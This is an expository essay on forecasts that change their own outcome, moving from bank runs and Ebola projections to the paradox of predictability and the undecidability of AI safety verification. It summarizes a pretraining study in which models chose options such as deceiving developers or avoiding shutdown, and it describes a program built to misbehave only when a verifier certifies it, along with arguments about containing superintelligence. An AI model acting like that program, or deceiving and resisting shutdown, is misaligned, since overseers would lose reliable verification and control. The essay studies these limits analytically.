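# Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions when the predicted system can react to the forecast

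## Forecasts whose subject can react to them

A forecast states what will happen, often as a probability, such as a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. People, firms, governments and some computer programs can learn of a forecast about them and change their behavior in response. The forecast may then come true, or turn out false, because somebody made it. Forecasters usually assume that announcing a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, which is nearly true for comets and the weather but not for subjects that can react. Economists and sociologists have studied this effect for about a century under names such as reflexive prediction and performativity. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers and regulators want to forecast how an AI system will behave before its release, and they then use the forecast to decide how to release it.

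### A bank run and an epidemic

The standard case of a forecast that makes itself true comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described a fictional Last National Bank that was solvent and well run in 1932. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm more depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank really cannot pay. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation" which provokes the behaviour that makes it true. He added that the prophet will point to the outcome as proof that he was right from the start. The outcome alone does not show whether he judged the bank correctly or caused the run.

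Merton mentioned the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Epidemics are the usual example. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, which projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if the current trend continued, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. Foreign governments sent staff, money and soldiers. By 27 December, Liberia had reported 8,012 cases, compared with about 226,000 projected from the original trend, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

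The forecast probably sped up the response, but it cannot account for all of that gap. Frieden and Damon, both CDC officials, wrote in *Ebola in West Africa* (2015) that the worst-case figures "helped stimulate a massive global response", though they were describing their own agency's success. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, before the projections came out on 26 September, and Meltzer and colleagues mentioned that the US government had already promised help. In Sierra Leone, reported cases exceeded the projection, at 9,409 against about 7,600.

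The CDC team had not made a false forecast either, because their figure of 550,000 cases assumed that nobody stepped up control measures or changed their behaviour. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, call such a figure a projection, meaning the consequence of one possible course of action, and keep the word forecast for a specific claim about what will happen. The CDC team also modelled the case in which help arrived, and projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by late January, against an actual 8,500 to 24,000. The 550,000 figure becomes a self-defeating forecast when someone announces it without the condition.

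Omitting a forecast's conditions also contributed to a dispute about COVID-19. Vikram Patel of Harvard complained that early models had spread panic by predicting enormous death tolls while hiding their assumptions. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* replies that the good modellers had stated explicitly that those tolls assumed no intervention, and that in an epidemic people's behaviour, the predictions and the disease all change together.

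### Definitions and a running example

If a forecaster announces probability p for an outcome, the response function g gives the probability g(p) that the outcome then occurs. The forecast is correct if the announced probability equals the resulting one, so that g(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of g.

This framing goes back to economics in the 1950s. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can alter them. That distinction is enough to define the two effects. Let q be the probability of the outcome if the forecaster says nothing, and g(p) its probability if the forecaster announces p. A forecast p is self-fulfilling if g(p) = p but q ≠ p, so that it is correct only because it was announced. It is self-defeating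 if p = q but g(p) ≠ p, so that it would have been correct if kept private, but announcing it made it wrong.

A forecast can be correct and still cause harm. Suppose Merton's bank has a 1% chance of failing while everyone is calm, and a 90% chance once people hear that failure is 90% likely. Forecasts of 1% and 90% would then both be correct, but announcing the second would probably ruin the depositors.

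Whether a forecast fulfills or defeats itself depends on how people respond to it. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's examples, a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, making the visitor more likely to watch it, while a traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, found both effects in hospitals. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because a model predicts that the patient will probably die, and the patient then dies. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably be back within weeks, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

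In an invented case, the release example, a company is about to release an AI system, and an evaluator announces a probability p that the system will fail. The system fails with probability 0.20 without extra safeguards and 0.02 with them. The safeguards are expensive, so the operator adds them only if the announced forecast is 0.10 or more. The probability of failure after the announcement, g(p), is therefore 0.20 if p is below 0.10 and 0.02 otherwise. The evaluator knows both failure rates and the operator's rule, and she wants only to announce a correct probability. What should she announce?

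### Ordinary error, chance and lateness

Many forecasts are wrong for reasons unrelated to how people react to them. Before publishing, Meltzer and colleagues checked their model against recent counts. It gave 2,618 Liberian cases for 9 September, when the authorities had reported 2,407, and its figure for Sierra Leone on 13 September was 7.6% too low. The public had not yet seen the projections, so these misses were ordinary error, which better data or a better model would have reduced. The useful test is whether the forecast would still have been wrong if the forecaster had kept it private. For deployed models, Fybish and Susnjak similarly distinguish data shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by the model's own use. The evaluator in the release example already knows both failure rates exactly, so learning more about them would not help her.

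Randomness alone does not make a forecast bad, either. Someone who gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on four has made a good forecast, and no single throw can refute it. Over many throws, one can check calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events forecast at 20%, for example, should happen 20% of the time. The release example also involves chance, because even a system with safeguards fails one time in fifty, but there the announcement determines whether the probability of failure is one in five or one in fifty.

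A forecast can also arrive too late to change anything. Record and Pershing simulated this with the standard epidemic model, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to removed (recovered or dead). They let the rate of contact between people fall in response either to current infections or to the forecast peak. When people responded quickly, the peak fell by about 8% in response to current infections and about 12% in response to the forecast. When people responded very slowly, the peak hardly moved, and the accuracy of the forecast made little difference. In the terms above, g is flat. Record and Pershing suggest that a self-defeating forecast may sometimes be desirable, because it may save lives even though it turns out to be false, while a correct forecast that people respond to too slowly may help nobody.

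### Why a safety verdict is a forecast

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that testing alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, and that such systems need a quantitative safety guarantee. A self-driving car can illustrate the components of their framework.

- The **policy** is the rule by which an agent turns its inputs into actions. Here it is the driving software. Formally, it maps every sequence of past observations and actions to what the agent does next.
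- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how those actions affect the world: roads, weather, other drivers. For each state and action it gives a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It gives a set because the modeller may not know the exact odds.
- The **safety specification** states formally which effects are acceptable. It assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, for instance the probability of a journey without a collision.
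- The **verifier** is an algorithm that computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set.

The verdict is the verifier's output reduced to "certified" or "not certified". Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and those with a sound bound rank near the top. A bound is sound if the true probability of failure is never higher than the verifier's figure. A sound verifier in this sense never certifies a policy that violates the specification, though it may refuse safe policies.

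The verifier's verdict is a forecast, however rigorous the proof, because the verifier issues it before the car has driven the roads in question, and it concerns what the car will do there and what will happen as a result. The objection that a proof is mathematics and predicts nothing has some force for claims about the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, though even these are claims about what the program will do when it runs. But Dalrymple and colleagues mostly want guarantees about outcomes, such as whether a person comes to harm, and for those they need the world model.

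The verifier's verdict is also a forecast that people read. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which could invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, which on a strict reading includes whatever people do because of the verdict. They do allow for flaws in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proved guarantee still holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 steps and an ε of 0.001. But using this bound requires knowing ε. A world model that omits the reaction to the verdict may be wrong as soon as the verifier issues it, and the error may be large. In the release example, the two failure rates differ by a factor of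 ten. The reaction is a central concern when an operator uses the verdict to decide whether and how to run the system.

### How a forecast reaches its subject

Forecasts reach the thing they describe by three routes, and an argument that holds for one of them may say nothing about the others.

**People and institutions act on the forecast.** The bank run, the Ebola response and the release example all work this way. The subject itself need not know that a forecast exists. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges more interest, and the extra burden may cause the default, though the applicant sees only the interest rate. Hiding such a forecast from its subject would not prevent the effect, and hiding it from the people who act on it would remove most of the reason for making it. This category also includes safety verdicts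 that decide deployment, the question of when a published forecast can still come true, and the theory of performative prediction, which deals with models whose deployment changes the data they are judged on.

Developers train language models on huge collections of text that include a great deal of writing about how AI systems behave or will behave, so forecasts about AI enter the data on which later systems are trained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing has an effect. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the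 misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs instead, amounting to about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same quantity of documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

The evidence that documents about well-behaved AIs reduce misalignment is stronger than the evidence that documents about misbehaving AIs increase it. Because Tice and colleagues had based the added documents on the test scenarios, they also tested the models on questions for which they had written no documents. On those questions, the documents about misbehaving AIs made no difference (the misalignment rate was 40% with or without them), while the documents about good behaviour cut the rate to 6%. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model given extra bad examples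 was less misaligned than the ordinary one, though Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents did leave a lasting increase. The documents were stories, news reports and research papers about AIs in general, not forecasts about the model in training. So the experiment shows that training a model on documents about AI can change its behaviour, but not how much a published prediction would matter among everything else in the data. The evidence on self-fulfilling forecasts about AI depends on this influence through training data, as does part of the theory of performative prediction, since companies retrain their models on data that earlier models have altered. Developers can hide a forecast from a system after release, but that does not undo the effect of training on it.

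**The predicted system reads the forecast or computes it.** Reading is the familiar case. Fybish and Susnjak mention the hospital patient who knows that "high-risk" cases get extra care and exaggerates his symptoms to get the label. A computer program that contains a copy of the forecaster's method and a description of itself can work out the forecast even if nobody publishes or leaks it. Hiding the forecast may therefore prevent a reaction from a system that reads it, but not from one that computes it. The diagonal constructions defeat a predictor by building a system that consults the predictor about itself and then does something other than what was predicted. They need only this route and don't depend on the operator, the public or the training data, so they apply even to a forecaster who knows everything about how the system works.

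## Devices that do the opposite of what is predicted

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes a box with a red light, a green light and an input for predictions about which light it will flash. If it receives "green" it flashes red, and if it receives "red" it flashes green. Ismael calls it a perfectly mundane machine, yet nobody can feed it a correct prediction. Philosophers call a system contrapredictive if it does the opposite of any prediction it receives about its behaviour. They have argued since the 1960s about what such systems prove, and more recent writers call the puzzle "the paradox of predictability".

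### The argument, premise by premise

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduced the argument to a few lines. They assume a deterministic world, in which the laws of nature and the state of things at one moment settle everything that happens later. A predictor must write down 0 or 1 at a set time. Some time afterwards the subject, which may be a person or a machine, chooses 0 or 1. They give the predictor perfect measurements and unlimited computing power, so that no practical shortage can explain a failure. With P for the prediction and A for the action, the premises are these:

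- **The task.** The prediction must match the action: P = A.
- **Revelation.** The subject learns P before it acts.
- **Contrapredictivity.** If the subject learns P, it does the opposite: A = not-P.

Revelation and contrapredictivity together give A = not-P. Combining this with the task's requirement that P = A gives P = not-P, which has no solution. The subject does 1 if the predictor writes 0 and 0 if the predictor writes 1, so the response function has no fixed point.

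The argument does not depend on free will or randomness. Rummens and Cuypers's example is a referendum voter who does the opposite of what is predicted, but they add that a programmer could easily give a computer the same disposition. Syrakos (2024) includes such a program in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*. It asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", reads the answer and displays the other word. Anyone who reads the code knows what the program will do with either input.

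A subject can also defeat a forecast without trying to. In the release example, the operator only wants to avoid paying for safeguards he doesn't need. But if the evaluator announces a failure probability below 0.10, the actual probability is 0.20, and if she announces 0.10 or more, it is 0.02. If she has to announce a single number, it will therefore be wrong.

### Subjects that work out the prediction themselves

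The paradox first drew wide attention in a version where nobody tells the subject anything. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a person who knows what information the predictor has, works out what the predictor will conclude from it, and then does something else. His proof assumes that the subject chooses rationally among two or more options, and that proving the predictor wrong is worth more to the subject than any difference in value between them. It also assumes that the subject knows the predictor's information and can calculate what follows from it before choosing.

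Scriven then argued by contradiction. Suppose the information correctly implies that the subject will choose option *a*. A rational predictor will therefore predict *a*. The subject, who can follow the same reasoning, chooses something else, so the information did not correctly imply *a*. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply either a false prediction or none.

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't stop Scriven's subject from defeating it, just as it wouldn't stop a program that runs its own verifier. Psychologists already knew that telling people what they were about to do could change what they did, but this didn't trouble them because they could withhold the prediction. Scriven wrote, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not". His subject must know what the predictor knows and finish the same calculation in time, so it has to be far more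 capable than the box with two lights.

A person can also infer a forecast from what the forecaster does, which falls between being told the forecast and working it out independently. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent reads a driver's bad record and turns down his application for collision cover. The driver can infer that she expects another crash, and he may drive more carefully and prove her wrong.

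Rummens and Cuypers hold that their version and Scriven's have the same logic. In theirs, the prediction itself causes the action, while in Scriven's the prediction and the action have a common cause, because the subject must at some point have gathered information about the predictor's situation. In both versions, the action depends on the prediction and is the opposite of what was predicted.

### Objections

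An early objection, which Rummens and Cuypers attribute to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, was that the predictor must be missing some information. They answer it by supposing that the predictor knows everything, including how the subject works, and writes 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that it will write 0 and that the subject will do 1. The predictor still cannot use this knowledge, because if it wrote 1 the subject would do 0. The evaluator in the release example is in the same position, since she can announce 0.02 knowing that the system will then fail one time in five.

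Announcing the reverse of its prediction doesn't help the predictor, though people new to the puzzle often suggest it. Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the subject responds to whichever prediction comes last, however many times the predictor reverses it.

Their own, much better objection to Scriven concerns how much calculation each side can do. Scriven's proof needs a predictor that finishes its calculation, because one that runs out of time has failed for an ordinary reason. It also needs a subject, which they call the avoider, that finishes repeating that calculation, because otherwise the avoider doesn't know what to avoid. But the amount of work each must do depends on how much the other does. Suppose, to simplify, that each needs one more step than the other has. A predictor with 1,001 steps finishes and correctly predicts an avoider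 with 1,000, but an avoider with 1,002 steps escapes that predictor. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations the Compatibility Premise, and said that Scriven had relied on it without noticing. They did not prove it false, but they saw no reason to accept it, and they took the fact that it led to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. That reason was unlikely to persuade Scriven. They also considered an avoider that can calculate for as long as it needs before choosing. If such an avoider is possible, so is a predictor with no limit on its calculation. When the two face each other, either both finish, and the Compatibility Premise is true, or both calculate forever.

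Scriven's argument still shows that for every predictor there is some possible avoider that defeats it. Lewis and Richardson accepted this, and it is enough to rule out a predictor that works on everything. They rejected the stronger claim that a single avoider could defeat every possible predictor.

Rummens and Cuypers defend the stronger claim for their own version against Lewis and Richardson, and against the statistician I. J. Good, who had also tied the puzzle to speed of computation. They concede that if the predictor may keep revising its answer, a fast enough predictor can always succeed by waiting until the subject no longer has time to react, though an answer given that late is hardly a forecast. If the predictor has to commit itself some definite time before the action, a subject that reads the answer has time to respond, however fast the predictor is. The box with two lights,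 for example, needs almost no calculation to do this. The speed objection therefore damages Scriven's version but not the version in which the prediction is revealed.

Stefan Rummens conceded in a later paper, *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), that a predictor that is part of the physical world can write down one answer while holding the correct one in its memory. It cannot reveal the correct answer without making it false. He added that even using the answer in secret is risky, because the predictor's dealings with the subject may give it away, as the insurance agent's refusal did. The same paper disputes Victor Gijsbers's claim that every version of the paradox rests on undecidability, meaning that no procedure could settle the question. When the predictor writes 0 by default, anyone who knows this can settle the question at once.

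A bystander can make a correct prediction too, as long as the subject isn't also trying to defeat the bystander. Scriven observed that a subject with *n* options can be sure of proving at most *n* − 1 predictors wrong. If the box can only choose red or green, and one person tells it "red" and another tells it "green", one of them will be right whatever the box does.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

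Scriven took his proof to mean that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Rummens and Cuypers think he confused two kinds of predictor. An external predictor stands outside the universe, knows its laws and initial state, and has no effect on anything in it. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, such as a person or a computer, and its prediction is a physical event like any other.

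They show the difference by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the initial state fixes the embedded predictor's output P and the subject's action A, which gives two equations for two unknowns. An external predictor adds a third unknown, its own prediction P\*, and a third equation, P\* = A, which it can always solve by reading off A. Requiring the embedded predictor to succeed also adds a third equation, P = A, but no third unknown. The initial state already fixes both values, and nothing guarantees that they are equal. Scriven was right that his predictor could not produce the correct answer, but the information did imply that answer.

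An external predictor has the advantage because its prediction doesn't affect the outcome. Syrakos illustrates this with a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots, only one of which lets it prop up the last domino. An outside observer who knows which slot the block is in can easily predict whether the last domino will fall. But if the observer has to announce "it will fall" by putting the block where it props the domino up, and "it will stand" by putting it in the other slot, the prediction will always be wrong, just as an insider's would be. Conversely, an astronomer is inside the same universe as Jupiter, but she can treat herself as external because her calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit.

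Ismael used the box to examine an idea from the mathematician Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. If this intelligence were forced to give its prediction to the box, either the intelligence or the box would have to fail. Since anyone can build the box, Ismael concludes that no such intelligence can exist inside the world.

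Even in Newton's physics, she argues, a complete list of past events doesn't settle what happens next. The laws also allow a world with all the same events plus one more body, whose pull changes the outcome. To settle the future, the list must be combined with the fact that nothing else exists, which an observer inside the world can never learn by collecting more facts. Relativity gives a similar result. Nothing travels faster than light, so a predictor can use information only from events whose light has had time to reach it, and influences from farther away can arrive before the box acts.

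Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, found a gap in this explanation. The predictor could guess, without knowing, that its list is complete and happen to be right. If it then calculated correctly, its prediction ought to come true, yet the box would still falsify it. Ignorance therefore cannot fully explain why the predictor and the box never meet. Dorst defends a solution that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later dropped. It treats the laws of nature as summaries of everything that ever happens instead of rules that make it happen. The predictor's announcement and the box's response are then part of what the laws summarize, so a predictor that feeds its guess to the box helps make the guess wrong. By Dorst's own account, this solution probably requires that future events do not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with modern physics.

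Ismael's 2019 paper also contains a second explanation, which doesn't depend on ignorance and which seems to cover the lucky guesser as well. 

To calculate which light the box will flash, the predictor needs to include what the box will receive, but that is the result of the same calculation. Even if the predictor has correctly guessed the state of the whole world, that state includes the predictor itself, so it still has to calculate its own announcement before it can calculate the light. Ismael reduces the problem to a question for a machine that displays its answers on a screen. If the machine is asked whether the answer about to appear is "no", it will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no". If it is asked whether the answer will be "yes", either reply is right.

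### Whether there is anything to explain

Several philosophers deny that this is a paradox. Dorst calls it "not really a paradox", because no possible world contains both a working box and a predictor that correctly tells the box what it will do. He still thinks it is worth explaining why the two can't coexist, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true to one that shows only that it is true. He reports that Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin argued in 2021 that a logical impossibility needs no explanation.

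Syrakos goes further and blames the wording of the task. When each button is wired to the light of the other colour, "Predict which light will come on by pressing the button of that colour" sounds like a test of knowledge but amounts to "press a button so that the light of the same colour comes on", which no button does. His algebraic version starts with x − 1 = 0, whose solution is x = 1. Suppose that you must report your answer as a number y, that reporting it changes the equation to x − 1 = y, and that your report counts as correct only if y = x. The reporting rule has then replaced a solvable equation with x − 1 = x, which no number satisfies.

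This is convincing as a point about determinism. The box is entirely predictable, and its existence is no evidence for free will. But it doesn't help a forecaster whose job is to publish. The evaluator in the release example faces exactly the kind of task Syrakos describes because the operator reads her forecast to decide on safeguards, not because of a philosopher's trick wording.

### How far the result reaches

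The argument applies only when the subject receives or works out the prediction and responds by doing the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers also describe a "fatalist" device that, unlike the box, makes every prediction it receives come true. People probably fall in between. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that someone may generally accept a forecast of his behaviour but defy it if he learns, for example, that the forecaster means to manipulate him.

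They also claim that when an action depends on its own prediction, a correct prediction will generally be impossible, and that the fatalist is an exception. Counting the possible cases suggests otherwise. A device with two outputs can respond to a prediction in only four ways: always output 0, always output 1, copy the prediction or reverse it. Only the reversing device makes a correct prediction impossible. With more outputs, the share of rules that allow no correct prediction rises, but it never exceeds about 37%. Real reactions are not drawn at random from all possible rules, so these counts are weak evidence of how often forecasts fail in practice, but they show that dependence on the forecast is not enough to make a correct forecast impossible.

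Vaguer predictions can also be correct. A subject choosing among a hundred options can defeat any prediction that names one of them, but a forecaster can safely predict that it will choose one of the hundred and, with some confidence, that it will not choose number 37. Scriven accepted this and remarked that forecasters usually want something more specific.

He was less careful about percentages. He wrote that if the predictor says the subject will choose from the first half of the options r% of the time, the subject can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. This falsifies a forecast of 30% or 80%, but a forecast of 50% comes true. To falsify that forecast as well, the subject needs a rule with a jump, like the operator's threshold at 0.10.

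## Programs that run their own verifier

Scriven's subject must repeat the predictor's whole calculation. If the subject and the predictor are both computer programs, the subject needs only a copy of the predictor and enough time to run it. Alan Turing used this idea in a 1936 proof about predicting whether a program will ever stop. The same construction works against a verifier that predicts whether a policy will be safe, but it limits such verifiers less than some writers on AI have claimed.

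### Turing's halting argument

Some programs finish and others run forever, for instance because they are stuck in a loop. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. Turing proved that no program can solve it:

1. Suppose a program H can. Given the text of any program and an input, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
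2. Write a program C that takes the text of a program as its input. C runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If H's answer is "stops", C goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", C stops.
3. Give C its own text. If H's answer is "stops", C loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", C stops.
4. H is wrong about C in both cases, so there is no such H.

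### Program D

Replacing H with a verifier V turns this into an argument about safety. V reads a policy's source code and outputs "certified" or "not certified". Program D obtains its own source code and runs V on it. If V certifies D, D does something the specification forbids. Otherwise, D complies.

A program can obtain its own source code, though this may seem circular because the text would have to contain itself. Programmers have long written programs that print their own text, known as quines, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that one can always write a program that obtains its own code. Jean-Yves Marion, who works on the theory of computer viruses, puts this theorem at the core of the study of self-reproducing programs. On an ordinary computer, a program can more simply copy the part of memory that holds its instructions, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025)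 point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

If V certifies D, D violates the specification, so the certificate is false. If V doesn't certify D, D meets the specification, so V has failed to certify a safe program.

V might also never finish. If V works by simulating the policy, then to simulate D it has to simulate D running V, which simulates D running V, and so on. D then waits forever for V's output and does nothing, which satisfies any specification that only forbids things. A practical verifier has a time limit and outputs "not certified" when time runs out, so this case ends like the previous one.

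### Why a sound verifier loses only a certificate

With Ismael's box, neither wrong prediction is worse than the other, but for V a false certificate is worse than a missing one. D would violate the specification if V certified it, so a sound V does not certify it. D then behaves safely but stays uncertified.

Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on what "not certified" means. If it means "unsafe", the refusal is a mistake, because D is safe. If it means "V found no proof of safety", the refusal is correct. Melo and colleagues describe a program like D, but their verifier must declare every system either aligned or misaligned, so it is wrong about that program whatever it outputs. A verifier that may decline to certify is wrong about such a program only if it certifies it.

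Anyone who knows that V is sound can prove in two lines that D is safe, because D misbehaves only if V certifies it, and a sound V won't. Let V2 be V plus a rule that certifies D. V2 is also sound, because D runs V and not V2, so a certificate from V2 doesn't make D misbehave. But one can then write D2, which runs V2 and misbehaves only if V2 certifies it, so V2 can't certify D2 without becoming unsound. As with Scriven's avoiders, each verifier has a program that defeats it, but no program in this construction defeats them all.

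### Cohen's virus

The computer scientist Fred Cohen used this construction to prove that no program can recognise every computer virus, meaning every program that spreads by infecting other programs. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, part of his 1984 paper on the subject, he supposes that someone has a perfect detector and writes a program that runs the detector on itself. The program infects other programs if the detector clears it and infects nothing if the detector flags it as a virus, so the detector is wrong either way.

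A cautious detector would flag Cohen's program, which would then be harmless, so the user would suffer only a false alarm. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, David Chess and Steve White of IBM extended his result. They counted an algorithm as detecting a virus only if it always finishes and flags exactly the infected programs. Under that definition, they found that a single virus that rewrites itself as it spreads can escape every detector, because for any detector, some version of the virus contains a copy of that detector. Each version still has detectors that handle it correctly.

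Cohen (1984) also found three kinds of computer systems that one could protect from viruses: those that limit how far information can be passed on, those that share nothing, and those that cannot run arbitrary programs. He thought only the first was of practical interest. Antivirus software became a large industry anyway, mostly by looking for patterns from known viruses, which his proof doesn't rule out.

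### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the halting result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem concerns partial computable functions. Such a function is the complete input-output behaviour of some program, which may give no output for inputs on which the program runs forever. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the theorem in its exact form, which amounts to this:

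*Let P be a set of partial computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then no algorithm decides, for every program, whether the function that the program computes belongs to P.*

If P is the set of safe behaviours, the proof turns a question about halting into a question about safety. Suppose the function with no outputs counts as safe, and let q be any unsafe function. For any program x and input w, we can write a new program that runs x on w and then computes q. If x halts on w, the new program is unsafe. If x runs forever, the new program never reaches q and is safe. An algorithm that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore solve the halting problem. If the function with no outputs counts as unsafe, the same proof works with a safe q.

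The theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour. A property of its text, such as being shorter than a hundred lines, can be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't, and still be easy to check. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) omit the restriction to behaviour in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* when they write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. (A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of rules and unlimited memory.) The slip matters because a verifier can use a checkable feature of the text to guarantee something about behaviour.

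The theorem also concerns only algorithms that answer correctly for all programs, so it allows a sound verifier that refuses some safe ones. But a sound verifier that always finishes must refuse infinitely many safe programs, because if it refused only finitely many, one could add a list of them to the verifier and get the perfect algorithm that Rice ruled out. So D isn't the only safe program it refuses, and some of the others may be useful programs that never run a verifier.

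### Whether AI safety is unverifiable

Alfonseca and colleagues argue from these results that nobody can contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T and then a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts, so a procedure that could always determine whether a program would harm humans would solve the halting problem. To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence can run any program and has at least one harmful action available.

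Containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, requires a control strategy that blocks the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They prove that no strategy can always do both, and conclude that, at best, we must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But all the errors can come from blocking harmless programs. A strategy that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless would block HaltHarm in every doubtful case, and this would lose little, since HaltHarm attacks humanity as soon as some calculation finishes.

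The assumption that a system can run any program also does not guarantee undecidability. An interpreter that runs any program it receives and prints the result on a screen is as general as a computer can be, but if it has no network connection, we can be sure it never sends an email. Undecidability arises when the forbidden action depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a related reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have formally verified an operating system, and in principle they could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds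 that a person with pencil and paper could also execute any program, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

I find that reply sound as logic and incomplete as reassurance, and CSER itself warns that complex programs may still have unintended consequences.

 

The reply applies most easily to software that people write by hand. Developers train large AI models instead of writing them line by line, and they increasingly let them write and run code, which is close to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume.

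Alfonseca and colleagues also illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that do the most before stopping. No algorithm can find them for every size. At the time, the best known machine with five states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and proved with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that 47,176,870 is the maximum. The result shows that people can fully solve a finite part of an undecidable problem. But it is poor evidence that the method will scale, because it was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years and the machines are far simpler than any AI system.

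Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 preprint makes the broadest claim, arguing that no verifier of a highly general AI can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe system) and tractable (finishing in reasonable time) at once. He grants that one can in principle check any single, fixed, finite system exhaustively, but objects that an AI able to rewrite itself won't stay fixed. No algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

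That conclusion doesn't follow from his theorem. Take a program that answers every question with 0, and a rewriting rule that adds 2 to even answers and disables any program that gives odd ones. The rule breaks some programs, as his theorem requires. But this program will answer 2, then 4, then 6, and it will always give an answer because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. The example is trivial and isn't general intelligence, but it shows that the theorem is about deciding all cases, and that a particular changing system may still have a proof. Gumbau Mezquita allows that the theorem stops applying if the designer restricts which rewrites are possible.

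He also proves that any verifier that checks finitely many behaviours, and certifies a system when all of them are correct, will certify some systems that misbehave elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of testing. He extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many behaviours, but a verifier can read the code instead. CSER's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Reading its code is enough to know what it does for every input. Nobody can yet do the same for the billions of numbers that make up a large language model, at least for a property as broad as not causing harm.

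### Limiting what D can compute

The race that Lewis and Richardson described applies here too. If D cannot finish running V, it must act without knowing the verdict, and V, with its larger budget, can work out what D will do. A verifier with enough resources can be right about every program within a fixed limit on running time and input length, including D.

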